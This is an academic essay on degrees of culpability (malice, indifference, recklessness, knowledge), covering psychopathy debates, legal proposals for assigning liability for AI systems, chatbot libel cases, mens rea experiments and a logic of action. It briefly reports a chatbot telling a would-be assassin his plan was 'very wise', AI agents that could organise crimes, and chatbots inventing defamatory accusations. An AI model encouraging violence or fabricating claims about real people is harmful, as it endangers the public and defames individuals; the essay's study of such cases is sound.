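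Philosophers have pursued the question mainly by arguing about an idealised psychopath, who reasons well in general but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) describes three positions. Gary Watson held in 2011 that psychopaths are cruel, but that others cannot properly hold them accountable because they are incapable of the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose. In terms of a distinction Watson had drawn earlier, cruelty is attributable to psychopaths, but they are not accountable for it. Dana Nelkin argued in 2015 that psychopaths are neither cruel nor accountable. Talbert, like T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, thinks they are both cruel and accountable.

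Talbert starts from what psychopaths have in common with ordinary wrongdoers. Suppose two people injure you to get something they want, and neither considers whether this is justified. One could have understood your moral claims if he had thought about them, and the other is a psychopath who could not have. Both knew what would happen to you and treated it as no reason to stop. Talbert does not see why you should be entitled to resent only one of them.

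Nelkin replies that failing to respect someone is not the same as disrespecting them. She borrows Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops, which can judge that a thing's flavour is a reason to eat it but can make almost no other practical judgments. If it eats you, its behaviour implies that your death does not matter. Watson considers Psychlops ferocious but too simple to be malicious. He thinks human psychopaths are different because they live among other people as colleagues and relatives, can set themselves against someone's aims, and sometimes wholeheartedly endorse the pain they cause. Nelkin doubts that these differences matter, since the psychopath is no more able than Psychlops to see other people's interests as reasons.

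Nelkin supports this with an argument from symmetry. A psychopath who likes beer, cigarettes and car chases might also like seeing people enjoy themselves, and sometimes make others happy for that reason. He does not do it for their sake, so Nelkin would not call him kind. By the same standard, a psychopath who hurts people because he enjoys watching it is not cruel. Talbert suggests that the first psychopath seems unappealing partly because of the beer and the car chases. If he took pleasure in giving people poetry, opera and good wine, they might feel something very like gratitude towards him. People hurt by the second psychopath could likewise feel something very like resentment.

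A psychopath who would be satisfied with an actress's convincing performance of pain wants a spectacle, and Nelkin is right that his pleasure alone does not make him malicious. But another psychopath might insist on a real victim. He must understand what pain is and that other people feel it, but he does not need to understand that their pain gives him a reason to stop. Malice, in the sense of an intrinsic desire for harm, therefore seems possible without any moral understanding.

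Indifference is harder to define by what the agent wants, because there is no desire to point to. Nelkin distinguishes it from insensitivity. An insensitive person does not recognize that someone's suffering is bad, whereas an indifferent person recognizes it and does not care. In her view, only indifference is a vice, and psychopaths are merely insensitive. Talbert finds a gap in this argument. Nelkin says that blame requires the *capacity* for moral understanding, but an agent who has that capacity and does not use it has not recognized anything, so he does not knowingly reject others' moral claims any more than the psychopath does. If indifference requires knowing rejection, then only people who understand that they are doing wrong can be indifferent, and many ordinary wrongdoers escape serious blame.

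That would be hard to accept, because it would excuse Duff's robber, Miller, if he never considered whether it was wrong to risk the man's life. Arpaly describes a milder case of moral blindness, a mother who runs her adult son's life and cannot understand what might be wrong with that, however often people explain it. Her son might reasonably resent her, even though she is as unable to understand this one moral issue as a psychopath is to understand any.

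The capacity for moral understanding may matter for a different reason, which is that it affects whether punishment is fair. Greenberg argued that awareness of a risk gives a person an opportunity to act on it. A callous person who is capable of moral understanding has a similar opportunity, even if he never takes it, and the psychopath does not. This affects whether others may fairly punish the psychopath, but he still gave no weight to his victims' pain when he decided what to do. Watson's position fits both points better than its rivals. Indifference that comes from incapacity is a defect in how an agent treats people, and it is fair to call it "callous", but the agent does not deserve to suffer for it.

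People who take the objective attitude to such a man still need to know whether he is indifferent or malicious. An indifferent man will leave others alone if he gains nothing by hurting them, so removing the gain may be enough to stop him. A malicious man wants the harm itself, so he will look for another way to hurt them if one is blocked.

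## The view that a machine should be judged by its conduct alone

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the AI programs of the time do not have intentions as humans do, so a court would not find a guilty mind in one. If liability required a guilty mind, a company could escape responsibility by giving a person's work to a program. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts instead compare the program's behaviour with an external standard, usually reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible when it falls short.

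They model liability for programs on the liability of employers, who answer for what employees do at work and can also be liable for training or supervising them badly. A company that puts a program to work would answer for the harm the program does, and a designer would answer for training it carelessly. The program itself would not be put on trial. Nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with software. A firm that uses a program to perform a trustee's duties would owe its clients the same exacting care that a human trustee owes them.

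The argument depends on why the law considers a person's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin think the best reason is to protect liberty. A newspaper that had to pay for every careless error about a politician might also stop printing true stories, so American libel law requires "actual malice". A program has no liberty to protect and does not keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. Greenberg's defence of the awareness requirement leads to a similar conclusion, since he based it partly on the freedom of people who might overlook a risk.

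But the people who build and use the program do have liberty, and the stricter standard would restrict it. This matters most in criminal law. After *R v G & R*, someone in England who carelessly burns down a shed, without noticing the danger, is not guilty of criminal damage. If reasonableness replaced recklessness whenever a program caused the fire, its designer could be convicted for the same kind of oversight. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal in detail only to libel and copyright, where the usual result is a payment, and it is much more persuasive there.

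### Five programs on the bend

Suppose software replaces the five drivers on the blind bend. The careless program makes no estimate of oncoming traffic. The reckless and indifferent programs make the same estimate, but the indifferent one gives harm to strangers almost no weight. The malicious program gives that harm a negative weight. The fifth program drives the ambulance.

Only the ambulance program's risk is justified under Hand's formula. A court applying the formula would separate that program from the other four, but it would have no reason to ask why each of them overtook. The reckless, indifferent and malicious programs, and the one that never considered the danger, would all have failed to take reasonable care.

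Judging a machine by its conduct alone helps the victims, who would not have to prove anything about the inner workings of software that only the company understands. Their injuries are the same whichever program hit them. But how to prevent the next crash depends on which program caused the last one. A better camera might fix the careless program, but it would only help the malicious one find victims. Ayres and Balkin's proposal partly addresses this problem, because it would require designers to test their systems thoroughly. A company that ran each program through a simulated bend with headlights in view would soon learn which kind it had built. Engineers would therefore still need to tell the programs apart in order to fix them, even if judges did not.

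Ayres and Balkin also propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Taken literally, this would be a mistake, because a crash is a foreseeable consequence of overtaking on the bend, and courts would have to treat even the ambulance program as intending one. They cite a narrower rule from the law of intentional torts, which treats a person as desiring only results he knows to be certain or substantially certain. Reasonable care gives a sensible result in all five cases without any presumption about intention.

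*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recommends the same standard to researchers as a target for the behaviour of AI models. Rane argues that they should study the type of mistakes a model makes as well as the number, because people can anticipate and work around a reasonable mistake. *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Rane discusses, shows how little the defendant's state of mind matters under this standard. Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, and when his neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, he said he would chance it. The warnings make him look reckless, but the neighbour needed to prove only that a prudent man would have taken more care.

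### Reading intent from how a system works

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, agree that humans should ultimately bear responsibility, but they want courts to examine the machine before assigning it. They describe a user who asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several smaller programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. Nobody can sue the programs, because they are not legal persons.

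Mukherjee and Chang propose that a court look at three observable features of an AI system. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of who and what caused the harm and use it to divide the fault among the developer, any company that adapted the system, the business that deployed it, and the user. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not claim that the system has a mind or deserves blame.

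For CreatorBot, the method would presumably begin with the system's records. If they showed that CreatorBot had identified protected material, predicted that the owners would object and sent its programs to copy it anyway, the case would look much worse than if it had mistaken the material for public data. A court that considered only whether the developer had installed reasonable filters might treat the two cases alike. The method therefore lets a court distinguish knowing about a risk from missing it and, to some extent, aiming at a result from merely causing it.

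The method does less well with indifference, because none of the three features measures how much a predicted harm counts in the decision. Good safeguards show that the developer cared, but a system may give harm to strangers no weight and still behave well because a filter blocks its harmful actions. The method could also reward ignorance. If a system's predictions count as foresight, a developer might prefer a system that doesn't predict harm or keeps no record of its predictions, much as the factory owner preferred not to see safety reports. A court could treat the missing predictions as a defect in the safeguards, but it would then again have to ask what a reasonable developer would have done.

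### Fault in the decision to deploy

In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay object that Ayres and Balkin give too much weight to a machine's lack of a mind. They regard legal intent as a tool that courts use to allocate responsibility, never simply to describe what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, even though corporations have no minds.

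The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Ayres and Balkin also rely on the legal practice of ascribing intentions, as *The Phantom Agent* acknowledges in a footnote. They differ over how much of the old vocabulary to keep. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat a program's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, and then attribute it to an identifiable person or company. American statutes on electronic contracts already work this way. When a program makes a purchase that no human reviews, its owner is still bound, because the decision to use the program for such transactions counts as the intent.

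In criminal law, Gervais and Nay favour a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. A court would examine the decision to release or use the system. With CreatorBot, it would ask who gave the system permission to create other programs, whether that person realised those programs might copy protected work, and what reason there was for taking the risk. These are ordinary questions about human recklessness, and they avoid the objection that careless designers would become criminals. They also preserve the other distinctions, though only for people. Someone who releases a dangerous system to save a week's testing is reckless, while someone who releases it to ruin a rival acts purposely, even if the system behaves identically in both cases.

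The weakness is that an acceptable decision to deploy can still lead to a terrible result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people online for physical tasks. An agent that departs from a lawful instruction could organise a crime in which no human knowingly takes part. The paper also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise", and police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. A human friend who intentionally encouraged him in the same words would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Krook would hold users strictly liable for dangers that are common knowledge and reserve offences of intent for those who knowingly bypass a system's safeguards. Strict liability would make someone answerable for such harms, but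 it drops the requirement of fault.

### Libel by chatbot

Libel cases have given judges their first real chance to choose between these approaches, because chatbots often make up damaging claims about real people. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT made up a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and lost without a trial.

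*One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision. A reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no recoverable loss. On fault, the judge considered the company's conduct and did not look for a state of mind in ChatGPT. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program known to make things up. In passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), the judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care could then protect a developer. Walters had offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken.

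Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, which requires at least recklessness about the truth. His lawyers used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence of it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes their argument that it was "hard to imagine" a defendant more aware that it was circulating falsehoods. The judge disagreed, relying on unchallenged expert evidence that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce such errors. OpenAI knew that some of its program's answers would be false, but not that this one was. The argument therefore fails for much the same reason that Simons's motorist is not a criminal for expecting an accident somewhere in 700,000 miles.

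Ayres and Balkin would have asked whether ChatGPT was a defective product, without comparing OpenAI to a publisher. Walters would probably have lost on that approach too, because he had not shown any harm or any precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. The larger difference is that, for Ayres and Balkin, a warning does not excuse careless design. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there will be none left to bring. He also notes that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

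Later rulings have gone against the companies, though none is a final judgment on an AI developer's fault. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, reported on a purely procedural ruling from January 2026, in which a federal judge in Minnesota held that Google had waited too long to move a libel suit by the company Wolf River Electric out of state court.

The Munich Regional Court has come closest of these courts to judging a machine by its conduct alone. Its 28 May ruling concerned the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to a press account relayed in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the judges held that the summaries were Google's own statements,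 since none of the linked pages made the accusation, and that Google could not avoid liability by telling readers to check the sources. The reported reasoning deals with the content of the summaries and whose statements they were, not with what anyone at Google knew. The court issued a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

A July ruling in an American case shows how much harder the question becomes when the law requires proof of a state of mind. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss the claim. She held that Starbuck must eventually prove that the particular people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice,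 but at this early stage she had to assume that his allegations were true.

One of those allegations distinguishes the case from *Walters*. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements appeared, and that Google did nothing. Eugene Volokh, the blog's founder, had argued that a company which learns of a specific falsehood and does not promptly take reasonable steps to stop it could be liable even under the actual malice standard. Before such a letter arrives, the company knows only that its program sometimes makes errors. If the people responsible read the letter and carry on, they are at least reckless, and their choice suggests that they would have carried on whatever they knew.

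Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives disliked. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Before any evidence was in, Judge Adams would not rule out that the program could examine its own design and had described it accurately. The admission seems very weak as evidence of what Google's employees wanted, because a chatbot that can produce a false criminal record can also produce a false account of its own purpose. A judge following Ayres and Balkin would not need the admission and would instead ask what a careful company does when it receives such a letter.

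### Whether people see recklessness in a machine

Juries often decide what was reasonable, and jurors may not share the lawyers' view that a program has no state of mind. The philosophers Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested this in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). They gave 347 people a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser, and varied the system's sophistication between groups. Participants were willing to blame the system, and their blame depended strongly on whether they thought it knew of a substantial risk. The more sophisticated the system was, the more likely they were to think it knew of the risk, and the more blame they shifted to it from its human user.

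In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer had 513 participants read about an agent that knowingly risked serious harm. Depending on the version, the agent was a human, a group or a robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants judged the robot's action about as wrong as the human's, blamed the two to a similar degree, and ascribed similar levels of recklessness and desire to harm to both. When given the option to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they mostly declined.

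These findings concern how people talk and judge, and a short story that describes a robot as knowing of a risk encourages readers to agree that it knows. Participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, which suggests some unease. Stuart and Kneer explain this by a reluctance to let the responsible humans escape blame once somebody has been hurt. The shift of blame in the fertiliser experiment is more worrying for Mukherjee and Chang's method, under which lawyers would describe a machine's goals and foresight to a jury in detail. A company's lawyers could use that description to make the machine look like the culprit.

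## Whether knowing about a risk or aiming at harm makes an agent worse

Jurors have to judge defendants' mental states, and the Model Penal Code assumes that they can do this well. A jury convicts a killer of murder if it finds that he acted knowingly, but normally only of manslaughter if it finds that he acted recklessly. In Colorado, a murder conviction can mean 48 years in prison and a manslaughter conviction can mean probation, according to *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014). Defenders of the orthodox view think knowing and reckless killers deserve different treatment because they chose different things. They also think an agent who aims at harm is worse than one who does not care about it, but Simons and others disagree.

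### Telling a knowing agent from a reckless one

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, gave American adults short stories about a man called John. In one story, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly, and only the middle sentence changed. In the reckless version, John is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks, but he leaves them there because he wants to start his carpentry. The whole project involved 1,326 people. In the main experiments, each participant read thirty stories, each in only one version.

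A group of 196 people rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9, without seeing any legal definitions. They rated purposeful harm highest, negligent harm lower and blameless harm lowest, as the Code assumes. But they rated knowing and reckless harm about equally. The ratings for these two differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six John was rated as deserving more punishment when he was reckless. People who had the definitions on screen throughout did not distinguish the two any more clearly.

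These participants may have seen the difference and thought it unimportant, or they may have missed it. To find out, Shen and colleagues gave another 201 people the definitions and asked them to name John's state of mind. They recognised purposeful harm 78 per cent of the time and blameless harm 88 per cent of the time. They did much worse on knowing harm (50 per cent), negligent harm (48 per cent) and reckless harm (40 per cent), though still better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Nine criminal law professors sorted the same stories with 84 per cent accuracy, so the differences were clear enough for trained readers to detect.

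The wording may have caused some of the confusion. The reckless versions stressed John's decision to go ahead, which the knowing versions left out. One of the five phrases used for recklessness said that he was conscious of the likelihood of harm "but simply doesn't care". That describes indifference, so participants who read it may have been punishing John's attitude rather than only his awareness of the risk.

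### What clearer wording changed

In 2014, Ginther, Shen and their colleagues tried to remove this problem in three experiments with 1,613 new participants. They first simplified the definitions, so that recklessness meant being aware of a substantial risk, with no mention of consciously disregarding it. Correct answers rose from 40 to 47 per cent for recklessness and from 48 to 63 per cent for negligence. The average punishments were 5.7 for purposeful harm, 4.9 for knowing, 4.8 for reckless, 3.4 for negligent and 1.4 for blameless.

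They then rewrote the reckless versions of the stories. They removed the phrases about John's choosing or not caring, and made the risk sound smaller in some versions. Changing "very likely" to "some risk" had the largest effect, raising correct answers for that phrase from 42 to 70 per cent. Across all the phrases, people now recognised recklessness 59 per cent of the time. That figure comes from nine stories that the researchers had selected partly because people found them easier to sort, so it exaggerates the improvement since 2011. But on those same stories, the clearer wording did not widen the gap between the punishments for knowing and reckless harm.

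Ginther and colleagues conclude that ordinary people can, under the right conditions, distinguish someone who is sure of causing harm from someone who sees only some risk of it, but typically consider them equally culpable. This is awkward for the orthodox view and for Alexander and Ferzan, who think the first person needs a much better reason for acting than the second.

Yaffe's model suggests an explanation that is less critical of both. The researchers deliberately gave John reasons that were plainly too weak to justify what he did. Suppose that leaving the planks saves him 1 unit of effort, and a crash would do 1,000 units of harm. If he thinks a crash is 10 per cent likely, he leaves them only if his weight on others' harm (*w*) is below 0.01. If he is certain of a crash, his *w* must be below 0.001. The second limit is ten times lower, but a reader could reasonably conclude that John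 hardly cares about cyclists in either version. On the blind bend, by contrast, certainty marked the difference between caring too little and scarcely caring. Stories that gave John a better reason might therefore produce the gap that these did not.

People also seem to distinguish knowledge from recklessness more readily when they can compare the two. In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley showed participants every version of a story together, and the participants assigned more liability to the knowing offender than to the reckless one. Shen and colleagues regard this design as a weakness, because it makes the differences obvious and a real jury hears only one set of facts. But anyone who says that knowingly causing harm is worse, other things being equal, is making the same comparison. Robinson and Darley's result is therefore some evidence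 for the orthodox ranking, even if it is a poor guide to what juries do.

### Suspecting a fact and knowing it

Many crimes depend on whether the defendant knew a fact, such as what was in his luggage. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) wrote nine stories of this kind for the six online experiments in *Decoding Guilty Minds*. In one, John carries a bag of cocaine across the Mexican border for his uncle, who reportedly spends time with drug dealers. In the reckless version, the uncle pays him a hundred dollars, John's sister doubts that the bag holds a birthday present, and the uncle says with a wink that it is just coffee. Participants had to work out what John thought, as jurors do. In a later experiment, the story also stated what he thought.

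The table compares the share of correct answers with the results from 2011. When participants had to infer John's thoughts, the evidence in the reckless and negligent versions allowed more than one reasonable answer, so "correct" there means the answer the researchers thought fitted best.

| John's state of mind | Causing harm (2011) | Fact, thoughts inferred (2018) | Fact, thoughts stated (2018) |
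|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Knowing | 50% | 81% | 76% |
| Reckless | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Negligent | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | 74% | 78% |

People recognised knowledge of a fact much more easily than knowledge that harm would follow. This is partly because the clearest stories showed John looking into the bag, and a future crash can't be observed in that way.

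Ginther and colleagues also asked whether John was guilty under a law that mentioned no state of mind. Fewer than half of the participants convicted him when the fact had not occurred to him, compared with 82 per cent when he suspected it and 88 per cent when he knew it. The researchers then added the word "knowingly" to the law and defined it. Under that definition, John should have been acquitted if he only suspected the fact, but 81 per cent still convicted him.

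The final experiment helps to explain why. Among participants who had been told that the law required knowledge, 33 per cent said that the suspicious John had it, compared with 18 per cent of people who sorted the stories without giving a verdict. Some participants seem to have adjusted their view of what he knew to fit the verdict they wanted. But many more convicted him than thought he knew, so others must have misunderstood or disregarded the instruction.

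Convictions rose steeply between the John who never thought of the fact and the John who suspected it, but barely changed between the John who suspected it and the John who knew it. Verdicts can't show how much worse someone thinks it is to know than to suspect, because a juror might convict both defendants but want a longer sentence for one of them. But the punishment ratings for causing harm show a similar pattern. They rose clearly between negligence and recklessness, and hardly at all between recklessness and knowledge. Ordinary judgment therefore supports the distinction Greenberg defends, between being aware of a risk and missing it, much better than it supports a distinction between suspecting and being sure.

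### A difference in the brain

People's judgments about someone's state of mind do not establish what it is, especially since people ascribe recklessness to robots about as readily as to humans. Iris Vilares and colleagues (2017) looked for a difference in brain activity between knowledge and recklessness. Volunteers in a scanner decided whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband through a checkpoint. In some rounds they were sure it did, and in others they knew only that there was a risk. The researchers used a machine-learning program to predict from brain activity which of the two situations a volunteer was in.

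In *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020), Jones, Montague and Yaffe, three members of the team, report that the knowing and reckless brain states differed and that the order in which volunteers received information mattered. The second finding is a reason for caution, because a smuggler's legal state of mind does not depend on the order in which he learned the facts.

The experiment is evidence that lawyers did not simply invent the distinction, although anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on the brain would expect some difference between being sure and being unsure. The result doesn't show that the law should draw a line there, since a program that can separate certainty from a 50 per cent risk might also be able to separate 50 per cent from 20. It shows even less about blame, because scanners can also detect whether someone is looking at a face or a house, and that difference has no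 moral importance. Finding no difference would have proved little too, because the two states might differ in ways that a scanner cannot detect.

A better test of ordinary judgment would vary John's certainty and the strength of his reason separately, and show some participants one version and others several. If people punished certainty more heavily only when John had a fairly good reason, they would probably be responding to what his certainty revealed about his concern for others, as Yaffe's model predicts. If they punished it more heavily whatever his reason, that would favour the orthodox view. If certainty made no difference even in a direct comparison, the line between murder and manslaughter would have little support in ordinary judgment. Whatever the result, a defender of the line would still have to explain why choosing a certain death is morally worse than choosing a probable one,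 without appealing to how little the killer must have cared.

### Harm that an agent does not care about

The Code separates purpose from the other mental states by what the agent aims at, but people do not use the word "intentionally" that way. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), the head of a company approves a plan purely for profit after hearing that it will harm the environment. Ginther and colleagues report that 82 per cent of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan would help the environment instead, fewer than one in four said he helped it intentionally. His only aim was profit in both stories, and he foresaw the side effect equally well.

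People sometimes judge that someone acted intentionally even when he thought the risk of harm was small. Pam Mueller, John Darley and Lawrence Solan (2012) wrote a story about an employer whose worker is electrocuted during an emergency repair. According to Ginther and colleagues, 35 per cent of participants said the employer had acted intentionally in a version where he thought the chance of injury was only 3 per cent.

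Knobe holds that the moral status of what someone does affects whether people judge it intentional. The philosopher Edouard Machery objects that Knobe has no principled way to tell whether moral status is part of the concept of intention or only influences how people apply it. The answer matters in court. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer warns that jurors who already disapprove of what a defendant did may be too quick to judge it intentional.

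People can call two acts intentional and still think one of them worse, so Knobe's result doesn't show that they see no moral difference between aiming at harm and not caring about it. Participants in the John experiments punished purposeful harm more than knowing harm (5.7 versus 4.9 in the 2014 ratings). This difference doesn't show that they object to purpose itself, because several of the phrases used for purpose described John as wanting or desiring the harm. None of the phrases described someone who caused harm on purpose but wished he did not have to.

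### The reluctant killer

Such people are central to Antill's case against the standard ranking. Women who kill abusive partners because they see no other escape are not rare exceptions. Antill cites the criminologists Angela Browne and Kirk Williams, who found that over half of purposeful killings by women had an intimate partner as the victim. Between 75 and 93 per cent of these women reported that the partner had abused them. Many had found no refuge and no legal way out, partly because some courts would not grant a divorce for abuse that did not threaten life. Antill adds that women in this position often go to the police, social workers or relatives before they kill.

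The law can punish these women far more severely than people who kill through unconcern. Antill notes that under federal law a negligent killing carries at most eight years in prison, while premeditated murder carries at least a life sentence. Derek Chauvin's most serious conviction, for unintentional murder, depended on an unusual Minnesota rule that lets prosecutors treat a death caused by felony assault as murder.

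Antill adapts Hand's formula to compare how much such people can have cared about their victims. For a gain G and a harm H, the adapted formula sets the same upper limit on *w* as Yaffe's model:

w ≤ G / (q × H)

Suppose an officer saves himself 1 unit of trouble by using a hold that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of killing, and a death counts as 1,000 units. His *w* can be at most 1 / (0.01 × 1,000), or 0.1. Suppose a woman is certain that she will kill her partner, and escaping from him is worth 300 units to her. Her *w* can be as high as 300 / 1,000, or 0.3, so her act is compatible with three times as much concern as his. The calculation is the same whether the death was her purpose or a side effect.

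The result depends on the strength of her reason. If escape had been worth only 50 units, her limit would have been 0.05, below the officer's. The formula also gives only upper limits, so she or the officer may have cared much less. Antill's comparison is most secure when the reckless killer shows extreme indifference, but that is partly because such a killer has a *w* of zero by definition.

A defender of the ranking can therefore object that Antill compares the best purposeful killers with the worst reckless ones, and that purpose could still be worse when everything else is equal. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks purpose never matters, but it does not justify a statute that applies the ranking to people whose reasons and concern for others differ enormously. Antill also thinks reluctant offenders are common outside homicide. People who steal because they are poor act on purpose,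 while a landlord who skimps on safety to save money may be only reckless, and so not guilty of many offences. Antill proposes punishing reluctant offenders less, without punishing callous ones more.

### The best case for ranking purpose highest

One traditional defence is that a purposeful agent aims at evil. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes such a person as "swimming head on against the normative current". Full concern for others means a *w* of 1, so an indifferent agent with a *w* of 0 falls short by 1, while an agent attracted by the harm, with a *w* of −0.5, falls short by 1.5. Antill accepts the arithmetic but replies that it applies only to people who want the harm itself. The abused woman regards her partner's death as bad, and kills him because she values her escape more. The argument is a good reason to treat malice as worse than indifference, but purpose in the Code is broader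 than malice.

Another defence is that purposeful killers persist, so they may get past a barrier that would protect people from a reckless driver. Antill replies that reluctant killers would take another way out if they had one, such as a shelter or a fairer divorce law. Drawing on research on policing, Antill argues that providing such alternatives is often easier than protecting everyone from people who do not care. This is a strong reply about who is more dangerous, but it leaves the two agents nearly even on blame, since each would have behaved better than the other in some circumstances.

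The trolley problem, which Antill uses to introduce the ranking, provides a better defence than either of these. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill a bystander, and in another, someone stops it by pushing a bystander in front of it. Both are sure that one person will die, act only to save the five, and would gladly do it without a death if they could. They may care equally about everyone involved, yet many people think the push is much worse. If those people are right, there is something wrong with using a person's death as a means, even reluctantly.

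This defence fits some purposeful killers better than others. The person who pushes the bystander needs his body to stop the trolley, but the abused woman does not need her partner for anything. She kills him to remove a threat, so the objection to using people has much less force against her. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's intentions can make an act wrong, though Antill reports wider agreement that intentions affect how much blame the person deserves.

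A practical argument also supports the ranking. Courts need categories that jurors can apply, and participants in 2011 recognised purpose 78 per cent of the time. Antill expects jurors to judge whether a defendant would have taken a less harmful alternative at least as well as they judge the Code's mental states. Their accuracy would be easy to match for knowledge and recklessness but fairly hard to match for purpose. Researchers could test Antill's prediction with stories like those about John.

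Antill's main cases are not ideal for settling the moral question, because they also involve domestic abuse, police power and race. Antill chose them partly for those complications, but a simpler comparison would omit them. Suppose a man has tried every lender and charity he can find, and then painlessly kills his rich uncle to pay for an operation that will save his daughter. Suppose also that a nightclub owner locks a fire exit to collect a few more entry fees, and a guest dies in a fire (an example adapted from Antill). The nephew may have given his uncle's life almost full weight, while the owner gave his guests' lives almost none.

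If people still judged the nephew worse after thinking carefully about both cases, it would be hard to maintain that blame depends only on how much an agent cares. If they judged the owner worse, they would be rejecting the Code's order. A defender of that order would then need to show that killing someone as a means wrongs the victim in a way that killing through unconcern does not, and that this makes the killer more blameworthy even when he cared more.

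## Whether logic and causal models can state the differences

People can compare the nephew with the nightclub owner using their ordinary understanding of words such as "aware", "risk" and "purpose", but a computer program needs definitions it can apply mechanically. Some logicians have written such definitions as formulas about what an agent knows and brings about. Other researchers have used causal models, which are sets of variables and equations for calculating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Both methods can state parts of the Model Penal Code's ranking exactly, but they handle knowledge and purpose much better than recklessness, and they handle indifference worst.

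### A logic of knowing action

*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) builds on a logic of action called stit, short for "seeing to it that". In this logic, time branches like a tree. Each point is a state of the world, and each path through the tree is a history, one complete way events could unfold. By acting, an agent rules out some histories, but it cannot pick a single one, because what happens also depends on everyone else.

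Broersen builds his definitions from four pieces:

- [a xstit]φ means that agent *a* sees to it that φ is true in the next state, whatever anyone else does.
- □φ means that φ is true on every history through the present state, so nothing anyone does now can change it.
- Kₐφ means that *a* knows φ. It is true if φ holds in every situation that *a* cannot tell apart from the real one.
- V means that somebody has broken a rule.

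The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then".

Let φ be "there is no crash", and suppose that waiting behind the lorry on the blind bend is perfectly safe. A driver who waits sees to it that there is no crash. A driver who overtakes does not see to it that there is no crash or that there is one, because a car may be coming or the road may be clear. Once the headlights are close enough, overtaking guarantees a crash.

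Putting the knowledge sign in front gives Kₐ[a xstit]φ, which means that *a* knowingly sees to it that φ. In Broersen's example, a train passenger who does not know he has a deadly contagious disease sits down next to a man and infects him. The passenger sees to it that the man falls ill, but not knowingly. Broersen also requires that a voluntary agent could have done otherwise. A man thrown off a building may know that he is about to crush the person below, but he has no choice.

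The simplest kind of duty makes no mention of knowledge:

□(¬[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V)

Whatever *a* chooses, if *a* does not ensure the lawful outcome φ, *a* commits a violation. This is strict liability. Broersen then adds the knowledge sign in different places to define duties that people can break only with a certain state of mind:

- **Recklessness:** □(¬Kₐ[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V). There is a violation whenever *a* does not knowingly ensure the lawful outcome.
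- **An intermediate level:** □(Kₐ¬[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V). There is a violation when *a* knows that it is not ensuring the lawful outcome.
- **Knowledge:** □(Kₐ[a xstit]¬φ → [a xstit]V). There is a violation only when *a* knowingly ensures the unlawful outcome.

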